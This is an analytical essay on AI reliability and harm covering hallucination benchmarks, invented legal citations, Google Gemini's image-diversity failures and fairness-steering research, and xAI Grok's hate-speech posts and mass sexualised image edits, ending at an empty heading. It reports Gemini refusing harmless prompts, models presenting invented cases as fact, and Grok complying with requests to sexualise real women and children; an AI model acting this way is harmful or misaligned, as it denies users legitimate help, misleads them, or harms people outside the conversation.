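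Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, then answering is worth, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because another specialised hallucination test would do little to change what developers aim for.

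The first half of this account is a theorem, but the second is an argument about incentives, and the paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring led models to invent less. Blaming benchmarks used across the field is also a little convenient for OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own post-training regardless of how public leaderboards score them, if it will accept a lower rank on some. It is therefore reasonable to demand that developers make models truthful, in the sense of not presenting guesses as facts, though no developer could promise that a model will never be wrong.

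### Two hallucination rates that count different things

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from under 2% to over 90%. Most of this spread comes from differences in the tests' questions and in the denominators used to calculate the rates.

The software company Vectara gives models news articles to summarise. The articles supply the facts, so the models only need to avoid adding to them. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the article does not support. For the 15 top models that Stanford HAI shows, the rate ranges from 1.8% to 5.4%.

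The range of 22% to 94% across 26 models, mentioned earlier, comes from a much harder test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put together 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and models must answer from memory, with no documents or search. One sample question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case. The instructions tell the model that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is

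wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers. The rate measures only what a model does on the questions it fails to get right, so a model that knows more can easily have a worse rate. The table shows this rate for three models. The first two were tested on the original benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on the current version, from which Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, has removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and its other figures are calculated from those two, so they are approximate.

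| Per 100 questions | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 16 | 79 |
| Wrong | 49 | 22 | 12 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 12 | 62 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% | 57% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | −10 | −6 | 67 |
| Wrong share of all right and wrong answers | 56% | 58% | 13% |

GPT-5 gets more than twice as many questions right as Haiku, yet its hallucination rate is three times as high, because it answers nearly everything. Fable 5.2 has twice Haiku's hallucination rate even though it gives about half as many wrong answers, on a harder set of questions. The last row, which Jackson and colleagues do not report, shows how often a model's definite answers are wrong, which is probably closest to what a user wants to know. By that measure, GPT-5 and Haiku were about equally bad, and Fable 5.2 is far better than either.

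A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. On the current version, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, but it is tiny by today's standards, so wide knowledge can hardly explain its rank. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their net score. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models they first tested.

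Neither test measures how often a model is wrong in everyday use. AA-Omniscience deliberately uses English-language questions that only an expert could answer, and Vectara's test has models summarize news articles. Vectara's test is closer to what a lawyer does when pasting in a judgment and asking for a summary, while AA-Omniscience is closer to what the lawyers in Mata did when they asked a model to recall cases from memory. A developer that advertises a hallucination rate should say which of these situations the rate applies to.

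### When the user states something false

In both benchmarks, whether an answer is true depends on facts about the world, but sometimes it depends on what a person believes. Suppose a client tells a legal assistant, "I believe my deadline is in June", when the deadline is in May. An accurate record of the conversation has to include both the client's belief and the fact that it is wrong.

KaBLE, a benchmark that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models can tell these apart. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and the researchers ran it on 24 language models. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks the model whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

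Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 dropped from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else. Models from GPT-4o onwards scored 95% on false beliefs in the third person and 62.6% in the first person, while older models scored 79% and 52.5%.

So the models could usually report someone else's false belief, but often failed when the belief was the user's own. One plausible explanation is that post-training teaches models to correct users' mistakes, so they correct the belief instead of answering the question. This is almost the reverse of flattery, where a model agrees with a false belief to please the user. A doctor or lawyer who takes notes with such a model could lose track of what the patient or client actually thought. The models tested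 are now old, and current ones may do better.

### What retrieval, abstention and checking achieve

The most common technical remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the user's request, and the model answers from those. The model then relies more on summarizing than on recall, and models make far fewer errors when they summarize. But this works only if the search finds the right passage and the model reads it correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary scoring in training still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

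Lawyers can also pick up invented citations from a search engine. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. According to the report, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so the prosecutor may not have intended to use a chatbot.

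The second remedy is abstention, training a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. The Gemini 4 scores show that developers can now make wrong answers rare among the questions a model can't get right. But users get fewer answers. Haiku left 62 of every 100 questions unanswered or only partly answered, and a user who wanted them all answered would have gone elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with modest knowledge suit systems with retrieval, because the software can send a question to a search tool when the model abstains.

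Checking catches many of the remaining errors. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool that looks up citations in a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. It would have caught the cases in Mata within minutes. Hicks, who writes for the organisation, says the tool cannot tell whether a real case supports the point a brief cites it for, and that this takes "a careful read". Commercial services can flag decisions that later courts have overturned, but they require a paid subscription. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case will notice that a brief has conceded a good argument. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes did this.

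These subtler errors can remain even after a brief is corrected. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, which a citation check could miss.

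Courts have responded by making whoever files a document responsible for checking its citations. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties can go well beyond a small fine. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of New York complains that such filings waste time and money and harm judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

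It is fair to place this duty on lawyers, who are trained and paid to read cases. But most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, which Hicks says people often do because they cannot get a lawyer. They can look up whether a case exists, but they may not be able to judge whether it supports their argument, and they are unlikely to pay for a service that tracks overturned decisions. The developer's part matters more for these users, because a model that reports when it has found no supporting case spares them a mistake they might not catch themselves.

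## Google's Gemini images and the requirement to be fair

A user cannot check a generated picture of "a doctor" the way they can check whether a court decision exists, because the request does not specify the doctor's sex or skin colour. The model has to choose those details, and over many pictures its choices may form a pattern that the user did not ask for.

### The skew that developers wanted to correct

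Early image generators mostly drew men in prestigious jobs. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, cites figures showing that more than 90% of the pictures of judges from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models dating from 2022, showed men, although 34% of American judges are women. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a study of 15,000 pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which found too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones.

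Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, repeated this kind of test on four versions of Stable Diffusion. They asked for people in 20 occupations, using five wordings such as "a headshot of a judge". Face-analysis software classified 76.4% of the people in the resulting 8,000 pictures as men. Even for the half of the occupations traditionally associated with women, such as librarian and florist, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. The skew did not shrink steadily from version to version. The third version, SDXL, produced the highest share of men (81%), and the last, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, produced the lowest (70%). The software can assign only two gender labels, though it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures. None of the four models is among today's best.

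Other models have different skews. The six open models in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), three models mostly drew chief executives, pilots and scientists as men, while OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women.

Part of the cause is the training pictures. A study of Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb found a stronger gender bias in images than in the accompanying text, so a model that copied the web's pictures perfectly would still give a distorted view of the workforce. The way these models generate pictures probably adds to the problem. At each step in turning noise into a picture, the software usually makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

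prediction used = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Gupta and Brown set α to 7.5, a common choice. A value above 1 pushes the picture towards the features that distinguish pictures of engineers from pictures in general. In the training data, these features include hard hats and blueprints, but also male faces.

### What Gemini drew in February 2024

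In early February 2024 Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to draw people, using an image model called Imagen 2. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that before the release Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of earlier generators, including violent and sexual pictures, and to show a range of people. He pointed out that Gemini's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

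Within three weeks users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. They also complained that it seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on a Thursday and published Raghavan's explanation the next day.

Raghavan wrote that Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as historical scenes. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He added that Google had not meant Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

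Raghavan did not say whether Google had changed the model itself or had software add words to users' requests. Adding words is cheaper, but its effects are erratic. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared plain prompts with prompts that also asked for diversity. When asked for diversity, Grok-2 drew few or no white people in several occupations, and DALL·E 3 made every chief executive and software engineer a woman. FLUX's images changed much less.

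The only change Google announced at the time was the pause, and it promised "extensive testing" before it let Gemini draw people again. Google's models have since resumed drawing them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reports a test from January 2026 in which Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 were each asked for "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, 400 times per phrase. More than 96% of the people in the 3,200 pictures were white. Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men. Balestrio reached the Gemini model through Google's cloud service, and Google's tuning in 2024 was part of the chatbot, so the chatbot's own pictures may be more varied. But a business that builds on the model through the cloud service will get mostly white people from prompts like these, which is nearly the opposite of what caused the scandal and close to the fault Google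 first set out to correct.

### Equal shares as a definition of fairness

Engineers need a definition of fairness that they can compute. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one that is common in this research. If a prompt doesn't mention an attribute such as sex, the model should produce each value with equal probability. Of 100 pictures of "a doctor", about 50 should show women.

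Their measure of unfairness is the deviation ratio. If C is the number of groups, then for each group the tester computes

|share of the pictures − 1/C| ÷ (1 − 1/C)

and takes the largest result. Suppose 85 of 100 doctors are men. With two groups, 1/C is 0.5, so the ratio for men is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.70, and the ratio for women is the same. A ratio of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means that everyone in the pictures belongs to one group. With three ethnic groups and shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, the largest ratio is (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67 = 0.40.

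Even a perfectly fair generator would rarely score exactly 0, just as 150 coin tosses rarely give exactly 75 heads. With 150 pictures and two groups, chance alone produces an average ratio of about 0.07. The ratio also ignores direction, so 85 women in 100 pictures of doctors would score 0.70, just as 85 men would.

### Steering the picture with a learned direction

Li and colleagues reach nearly equal shares without retraining the image model. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which a program called a text encoder first turns the prompt into a table of numbers with 77 rows and 768 columns. The image model uses this table at every denoising step, so changing the numbers changes the picture. Li and colleagues look for a change that makes the person male or female and leaves everything else alone.

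The obvious way to find it is to encode "a person" and "a male person" and subtract one table from the other. They tried this kind of subtraction, and it altered much else in the picture as well. So they learn the change, which they call a direction, by training:

1. They start from noise with the prompt "a person" and add a trial direction to its table.
2. At each denoising step, the unmodified model also predicts the noise for "a male person", with the exaggeration described above. This prediction is the target.
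3. The software adjusts the direction to reduce the squared difference between the prediction for "a person" plus the direction and the target.
4. It carries the adjusted direction into the next step and repeats.

The model's weights stay fixed, and nobody has to collect or label pictures, because the method uses what the model would already draw for "a male person". Learning every cell of a direction separately would mean learning 59,136 numbers. Li and colleagues found that directions learned this way often warped the pictures, so they build each direction by multiplying a column of 77 numbers by a row of 768, which leaves only 845 numbers to learn.

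When a user asks for "a photo of a doctor", the software picks the male or the female direction at random, with equal probability, and adds it to the prompt's table. For ethnicity, it picks among the Black, white and Asian directions.

Li and colleagues tested this on 36 professions with 150 pictures each. The average deviation ratio for sex fell from 0.68 to 0.19, which means the larger group's average share fell from 84% to about 60%. The ratio for ethnicity fell from 0.55 to 0.13. Some stereotypes were harder to remove, and the ratio for hairdressers fell only from 0.77 to 0.32. The method also worked on prompts for "a successful" member of each profession, which tend to produce stronger stereotypes.

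This amounts to a hidden coin toss before each picture, made without checking whether the prompt left the matter open. The software would do the same for "a photo of the Pope". The fairness tests used only professions, where either result is plausible, so they could not have revealed the fault that embarrassed Google.

### RespoDiff and the cost in picture quality

Steering can also reduce image quality. FID, a common measure of it, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025) report in *RespoDiff* that an earlier steering method cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's deviation ratio for sex from 0.68 to 0.17 but raised its FID from 14.1 to 23.6.

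RespoDiff tries to avoid this by learning two adjustments together, both applied in the middle of the denoising network instead of to the text. The first pushes the picture of "a person" towards, say, a woman, and the second pulls the result back towards what the original model would have drawn. With both, the deviation ratio fell to 0.14 for sex and from 0.56 to 0.16 for ethnicity. FID was 14.9 for the version that balances sex, close to the original model's, and 12.8 for the version that balances ethnicity, slightly better than the original's.

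The two adjustments work against each other. When Sreelatha and colleagues removed the second adjustment, the deviation ratio for sex improved to 0.12, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. When they gave it eight times its usual weight, quality improved and the ratio rose to 0.29. On SDXL, a larger model, the ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.26, which still left much of the skew. They also point out that someone has to name the groups in advance.

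Neither these quality scores nor the deviation ratio measures historical accuracy, so a sharp, well-lit picture of a Black Viking would probably do well on all of them.

### Three targets that a prompt rarely chooses between

A generator could aim for equal shares, the shares in the real population, or the facts of a historical scene. The table uses Gupta and Brown's figures to compare the first two targets. Its last column gives the deviation ratio of a hypothetical generator that reproduced the American workforce exactly.

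| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in the pictures (four models) | Deviation ratio if pictures matched the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4% | 0–3% | 0.92 |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% | 0.04 |
| Cleaner | 46% | 8–20% | 0.08 |
| Teacher | 74% | 17–55% | 0.48 |
| Social worker | 82% | 20–55% | 0.64 |

The case for equal shares is that a user who asks for "a construction worker" hasn't asked for the images to match the makeup of the workforce. Pictures also influence what people think is normal, and a generator that copies today's workforce helps preserve whatever discrimination shaped it. Equal shares need no data and don't vary by country or year, but they depend on which groups are listed. Li and colleagues aim for a third each of Black, white and Asian people, which matches few real populations and leaves out Latin Americans unless the software assigns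 them to one of the three groups.

Images that match population shares have the advantage of being accurate. If half the construction workers in a government's brochures were women, readers might conclude that the industry had no problem recruiting them. But someone has to choose which population to use. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared pictures with German employment statistics, while Gupta and Brown used American ones. The job title can matter as much as the country. The 46% for cleaners in the table is an average of two official categories, janitors (29% women) and housekeepers (89%), and nobody can tell which a user had in mind.

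Historical accuracy should come first when the prompt names a real person or event. A picture of the American Founding Fathers that changes their race is false in much the same way as an invented court case. Most historical prompts are less specific, and accuracy then means matching the population of the time. A picture of "a doctor in 1900" could show a woman, since some doctors were women by then, but a hundred pictures with fifty women would mislead. A director planning a play about the Founding Fathers with a mixed cast, however, may want a historically inaccurate picture.

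Raghavan's post suggests a sensible order for these aims. The model should first follow any attribute the user states, then respect what the historical or cultural context fixes, and vary only what is left. A developer can defend either equal or population shares for the remaining attributes, if it says which it uses and lets users override it. The choice matters a great deal for construction workers but not for the scientists in the table, because 18% women is far too low by either standard. Deciding what a prompt leaves open is the harder engineering problem, and the deviation ratio doesn't measure how well a model does that.

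### The 2025 order against "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures later became an argument for changing federal purchasing rules. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes a "major AI model" for changing the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the faults it attributes to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

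The binding rules cover models that answer in natural language, so they don't directly apply to stand-alone image generators, even though the order's first example is about images. In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, partly filled this gap with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to use the guidance for image tools "where practicable". It also required them to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

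Agencies now apply the order in different ways. A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract templates that buyers can adapt, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has softened its wording. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to its summer draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, drops the ban on partisan judgments and nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government can still test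 models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend them at any time.

City Journal published a defence of the order by a writer who had helped the administration define "woke AI". The writer argues that every AI company chooses values for its models, so the government may as well buy only from those that choose neutrality. But if every model embodies chosen values, none is neutral, which weakens the argument. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor, supports part of it in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, calling complete neutrality a fantasy but arguing that the government can reasonably ask for a weaker kind, in which a model doesn't volunteer firm opinions on disputed issues unless it makes clear that it is doing so. Rozenshtein also thinks the order is probably constitutional, since it covers only what the government buys.

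EFF replies that large contracts change what companies sell to everyone, and it expects developers to abandon their work on reducing bias. It reports that language models already recommend more convictions, harsher sentences and less prestigious jobs for people of colour. This kind of bias is easier to judge than a skewed set of pictures, since hardly anyone would defend a model that recommended longer sentences based on race. It can also be tested directly, by changing only the detail in a case that suggests the person's race and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

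The word "intentionally" supports EFF's concern. A skew that a model picks up from its training data is not intentional, so it does not break the neutrality principle, but a developer's attempt to correct it might. The developer could answer that the truth-seeking principle supports the correction, because pictures or stories that show nearly all scientists as men are inaccurate. The outcome will depend on the official who reads the contract.

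Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the enforcement of Vought's guidance, objecting that it lets vendors evaluate their own models, sends users' complaints to the vendor instead of the government, and asks agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. In March 2026 the government was still expanding its use of xAI's Grok, although Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral.

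## Grok's hate speech and sexual images, and the requirement to refuse harm

Grok, the chatbot that Hickok's organisation warned about, comes from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. People can use it in an app, on a website, or by mentioning its account on the social network X, where it replies publicly. In July 2025 the account caused a scandal by praising Hitler, mostly in reply to people who had not asked for anything of the kind. It caused another around New Year 2026, when it altered photographs of real women and children at users' request to show them in bikinis or sexual poses.

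Toxic output and compliance with harmful requests are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. A model can produce toxic output, such as slurs or praise for mass murder, in reply to an innocent question, so the developer has to make such output unlikely whatever the user types. When a model complies with a harmful request, it gives the user what they wanted when it should have refused, and the victim is usually someone outside the conversation.

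### The posts of July 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's system instructions after an embarrassment in May 2025. On 6 July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok's account called itself "MechaHitler", made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with supposed hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and said it had taken steps to stop Grok from posting hate speech.

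Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that a change to the software around the model had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Grok had been instructed to be blunt, not to fear offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist views from the threads it joined, and the underlying language model was not at fault.

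xAI's explanation is plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of a hateful post makes a hateful reply more likely, but it understates the failure of the model's training. Post-training is supposed to keep some answers improbable under any instructions, and a few sentences about bluntness should not have been enough to undo it. The instructions xAI blamed were also different from the line outsiders had read, so the published instructions did not include everything that went into Grok's replies.

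Poland's digital minister said the government would report xAI to the European Commission. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, though for insulting President Erdoğan. Neither step is known to have led to a fine.

### Photographs altered on request

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

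On 8 or 9 January (reports differ) X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Lawfare objected that Musk had started charging for the feature instead of taking it offline until xAI had better safeguards. On 14 January X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the new limits did not cover Grok's app or website.

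xAI did not answer their questions. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treats the episode as misconduct by users. It doesn't explain why the tool complied. In June 2026 Wired could still find dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

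### How researchers counted the images

The best-known figure, three million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's table. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (5 January 2026) gave an earlier count, as did the researcher Genevieve Oh, whose analysis covered 24 hours, according to Futurism.

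| Count | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random 20,000 images from an 11-day period beginning 29 December, sorted with AI help | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
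| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours of images | Sexualised images | 85% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each group counted. Conger and colleagues left out men and children and describe their estimate as conservative, while CCDH included everyone. CCDH's definition also covers images regardless of consent or whether the person is real, so its three million includes any pictures that adults requested of themselves in swimwear. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many of the images showed a real person who had not consented.

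The figures for children are based on small numbers of images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, about 0.5%, and from this estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging ages. AI Forensics' *Flash Report* used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and 2% of the images seemed to show people aged 18 or younger. The researchers reviewed those and found 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal attire, about 0.15% of the sample. Some images in the set showed children under five.

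*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's finding, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and some sexualised pictures of children may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even the lowest of these estimates would mean thousands of sexualised pictures of children in under two weeks.

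### Five layers of defence

A developer can try to prevent such output at several stages, starting with the selection of training data. It can remove hateful pages and sexual images of children before the model learns from them. This helps, but a model that has never seen hate speech is also bad at recognising it, and an image model that has learned separately what faces and bodies look like can still combine them. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If they are true, this safeguard failed badly. xAI's statements about July 2025 did not mention training data.

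In July 2025, xAI's own instructions overrode Grok's post-training to refuse harmful requests. In the image episode, Grok publicly complied with straightforward requests for sexual images millions of times. Either xAI hadn't trained it to refuse them or the training was very weak, and outsiders can't tell which.

System instructions are the easiest layer to change, since a developer can edit them in minutes without retraining the model, but this also makes them easy to get wrong. xAI admits that they caused the hate speech in July. Their role in the sexual images is less clear, though xAI had already made a commercial decision to allow sexual content when it introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025.

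Safety filters work even when the model doesn't refuse. In July, xAI promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which suggests that the account had no effective filter until then. For photographs, the restrictions of 14 January show that X could block many of these requests once it chose to. It had released the feature without those restrictions, and it left the app and website unrestricted afterwards.

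The last layer is account enforcement, such as suspending users and reporting them to the police. It was irrelevant in July 2025, when the offending account was xAI's own. In January 2026, xAI could use it only after a picture was public, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates that CCDH's estimate amounts to 190 images a minute. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other people were suing xAI on the theory that the company was to blame.

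The layers also need staff. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. I think this is the most telling detail of the affair, because so small a team could hardly have tested an image tool properly before its release.

### How testers measure refusal

AILuminate, the safety benchmark mentioned earlier, comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It sends a model thousands of written requests in twelve hazard categories:

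- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, non-violent crimes and child sexual exploitation
- weapons of mass destruction, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, invasion of privacy and breach of intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialised advice (for example on medicine or law)

Software judges whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. Most grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system built from small open models. A "Good" model breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference, and a "Very Good" model does so less than half as often. If the reference broke the rules in 4% of its answers, a "Good" model could do so in up to 6%. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of fewer than one violation per thousand answers.

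HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages five existing tests that cover social bias, harmful requests and the refusal of harmless ones. Recent leading models score close together near the top of its 0-to-1 scale, partly because averaging reduces the effect of a poor result on any one test. A model that was perfect on four tests and failed 20% of the questions on the fifth would still score 0.96. Scores this close together are little help in judging which model is safer.

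Scores fall when testers try to defeat the safeguards, but Grok's users hardly needed to try. Neither benchmark would have detected the problem, because both grade written answers and the failure was in a photo-editing tool. A good score on either is evidence only about the text model.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) includes 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as questions about how to kill weeds or computer programs, and 600 toxic ones. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more of the toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Newer models may be better at distinguishing harmless requests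 from toxic ones. Stanford HAI also reports recent studies in which gains in safety came with losses in accuracy.

Over-refusal is worse in practice because few requests are harmful. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless.

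### Where to draw the line

Those numbers are the best argument for a permissive chatbot. A history teacher needs examples of Nazi propaganda, a novelist may want a bigoted character, and many adults want legal erotica. Musk has marketed Grok as the chatbot that won't lecture such people. The line that xAI added in July 2025 can also be defended as written, since it specified well-substantiated claims and the posts that followed were not well substantiated.

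The argument against refusing too much is much weaker for photographs of real people. Lawfare points out that Musk chose to post the bikini pictures of himself, while the women in the other pictures made no such choice. A model can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it consents. Refusing to undress anyone by default inconveniences a few honest users, such as people trying on swimwear, but a company can serve them with a separate product that checks consent. No rule this simple works for hate speech, because the same sentence can be propaganda or a quotation in a lesson. A developer should therefore accept some harmful compliance on political and historical questions to avoid refusing too much, but almost none on images like these.

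Hate speech and sexual images can also overlap. Futurism describes a trend in early January of people asking Grok to put women in swastika bikinis, and one of the targets was a Holocaust survivor. Because users had requested the hateful content, a rule about real people's photographs would have stopped it without any judgement about politics.

### What regulators have done about X

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, announced in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* that it is examining whether X protected its users from illegal images. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation excludes xAI because the law gives Ofcom little power over images that a standalone chatbot creates, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). It therefore covers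 Grok's account on X but not the standalone Grok app, which continued to make such images.

Ofcom must send X a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final one. In October 2026 Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case. That month it also warned X about how well X removes illegal hate and terrorist content, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports.

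The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. By early December 2026 it had not reached a decision. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing.

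### The European ban on "nudification"

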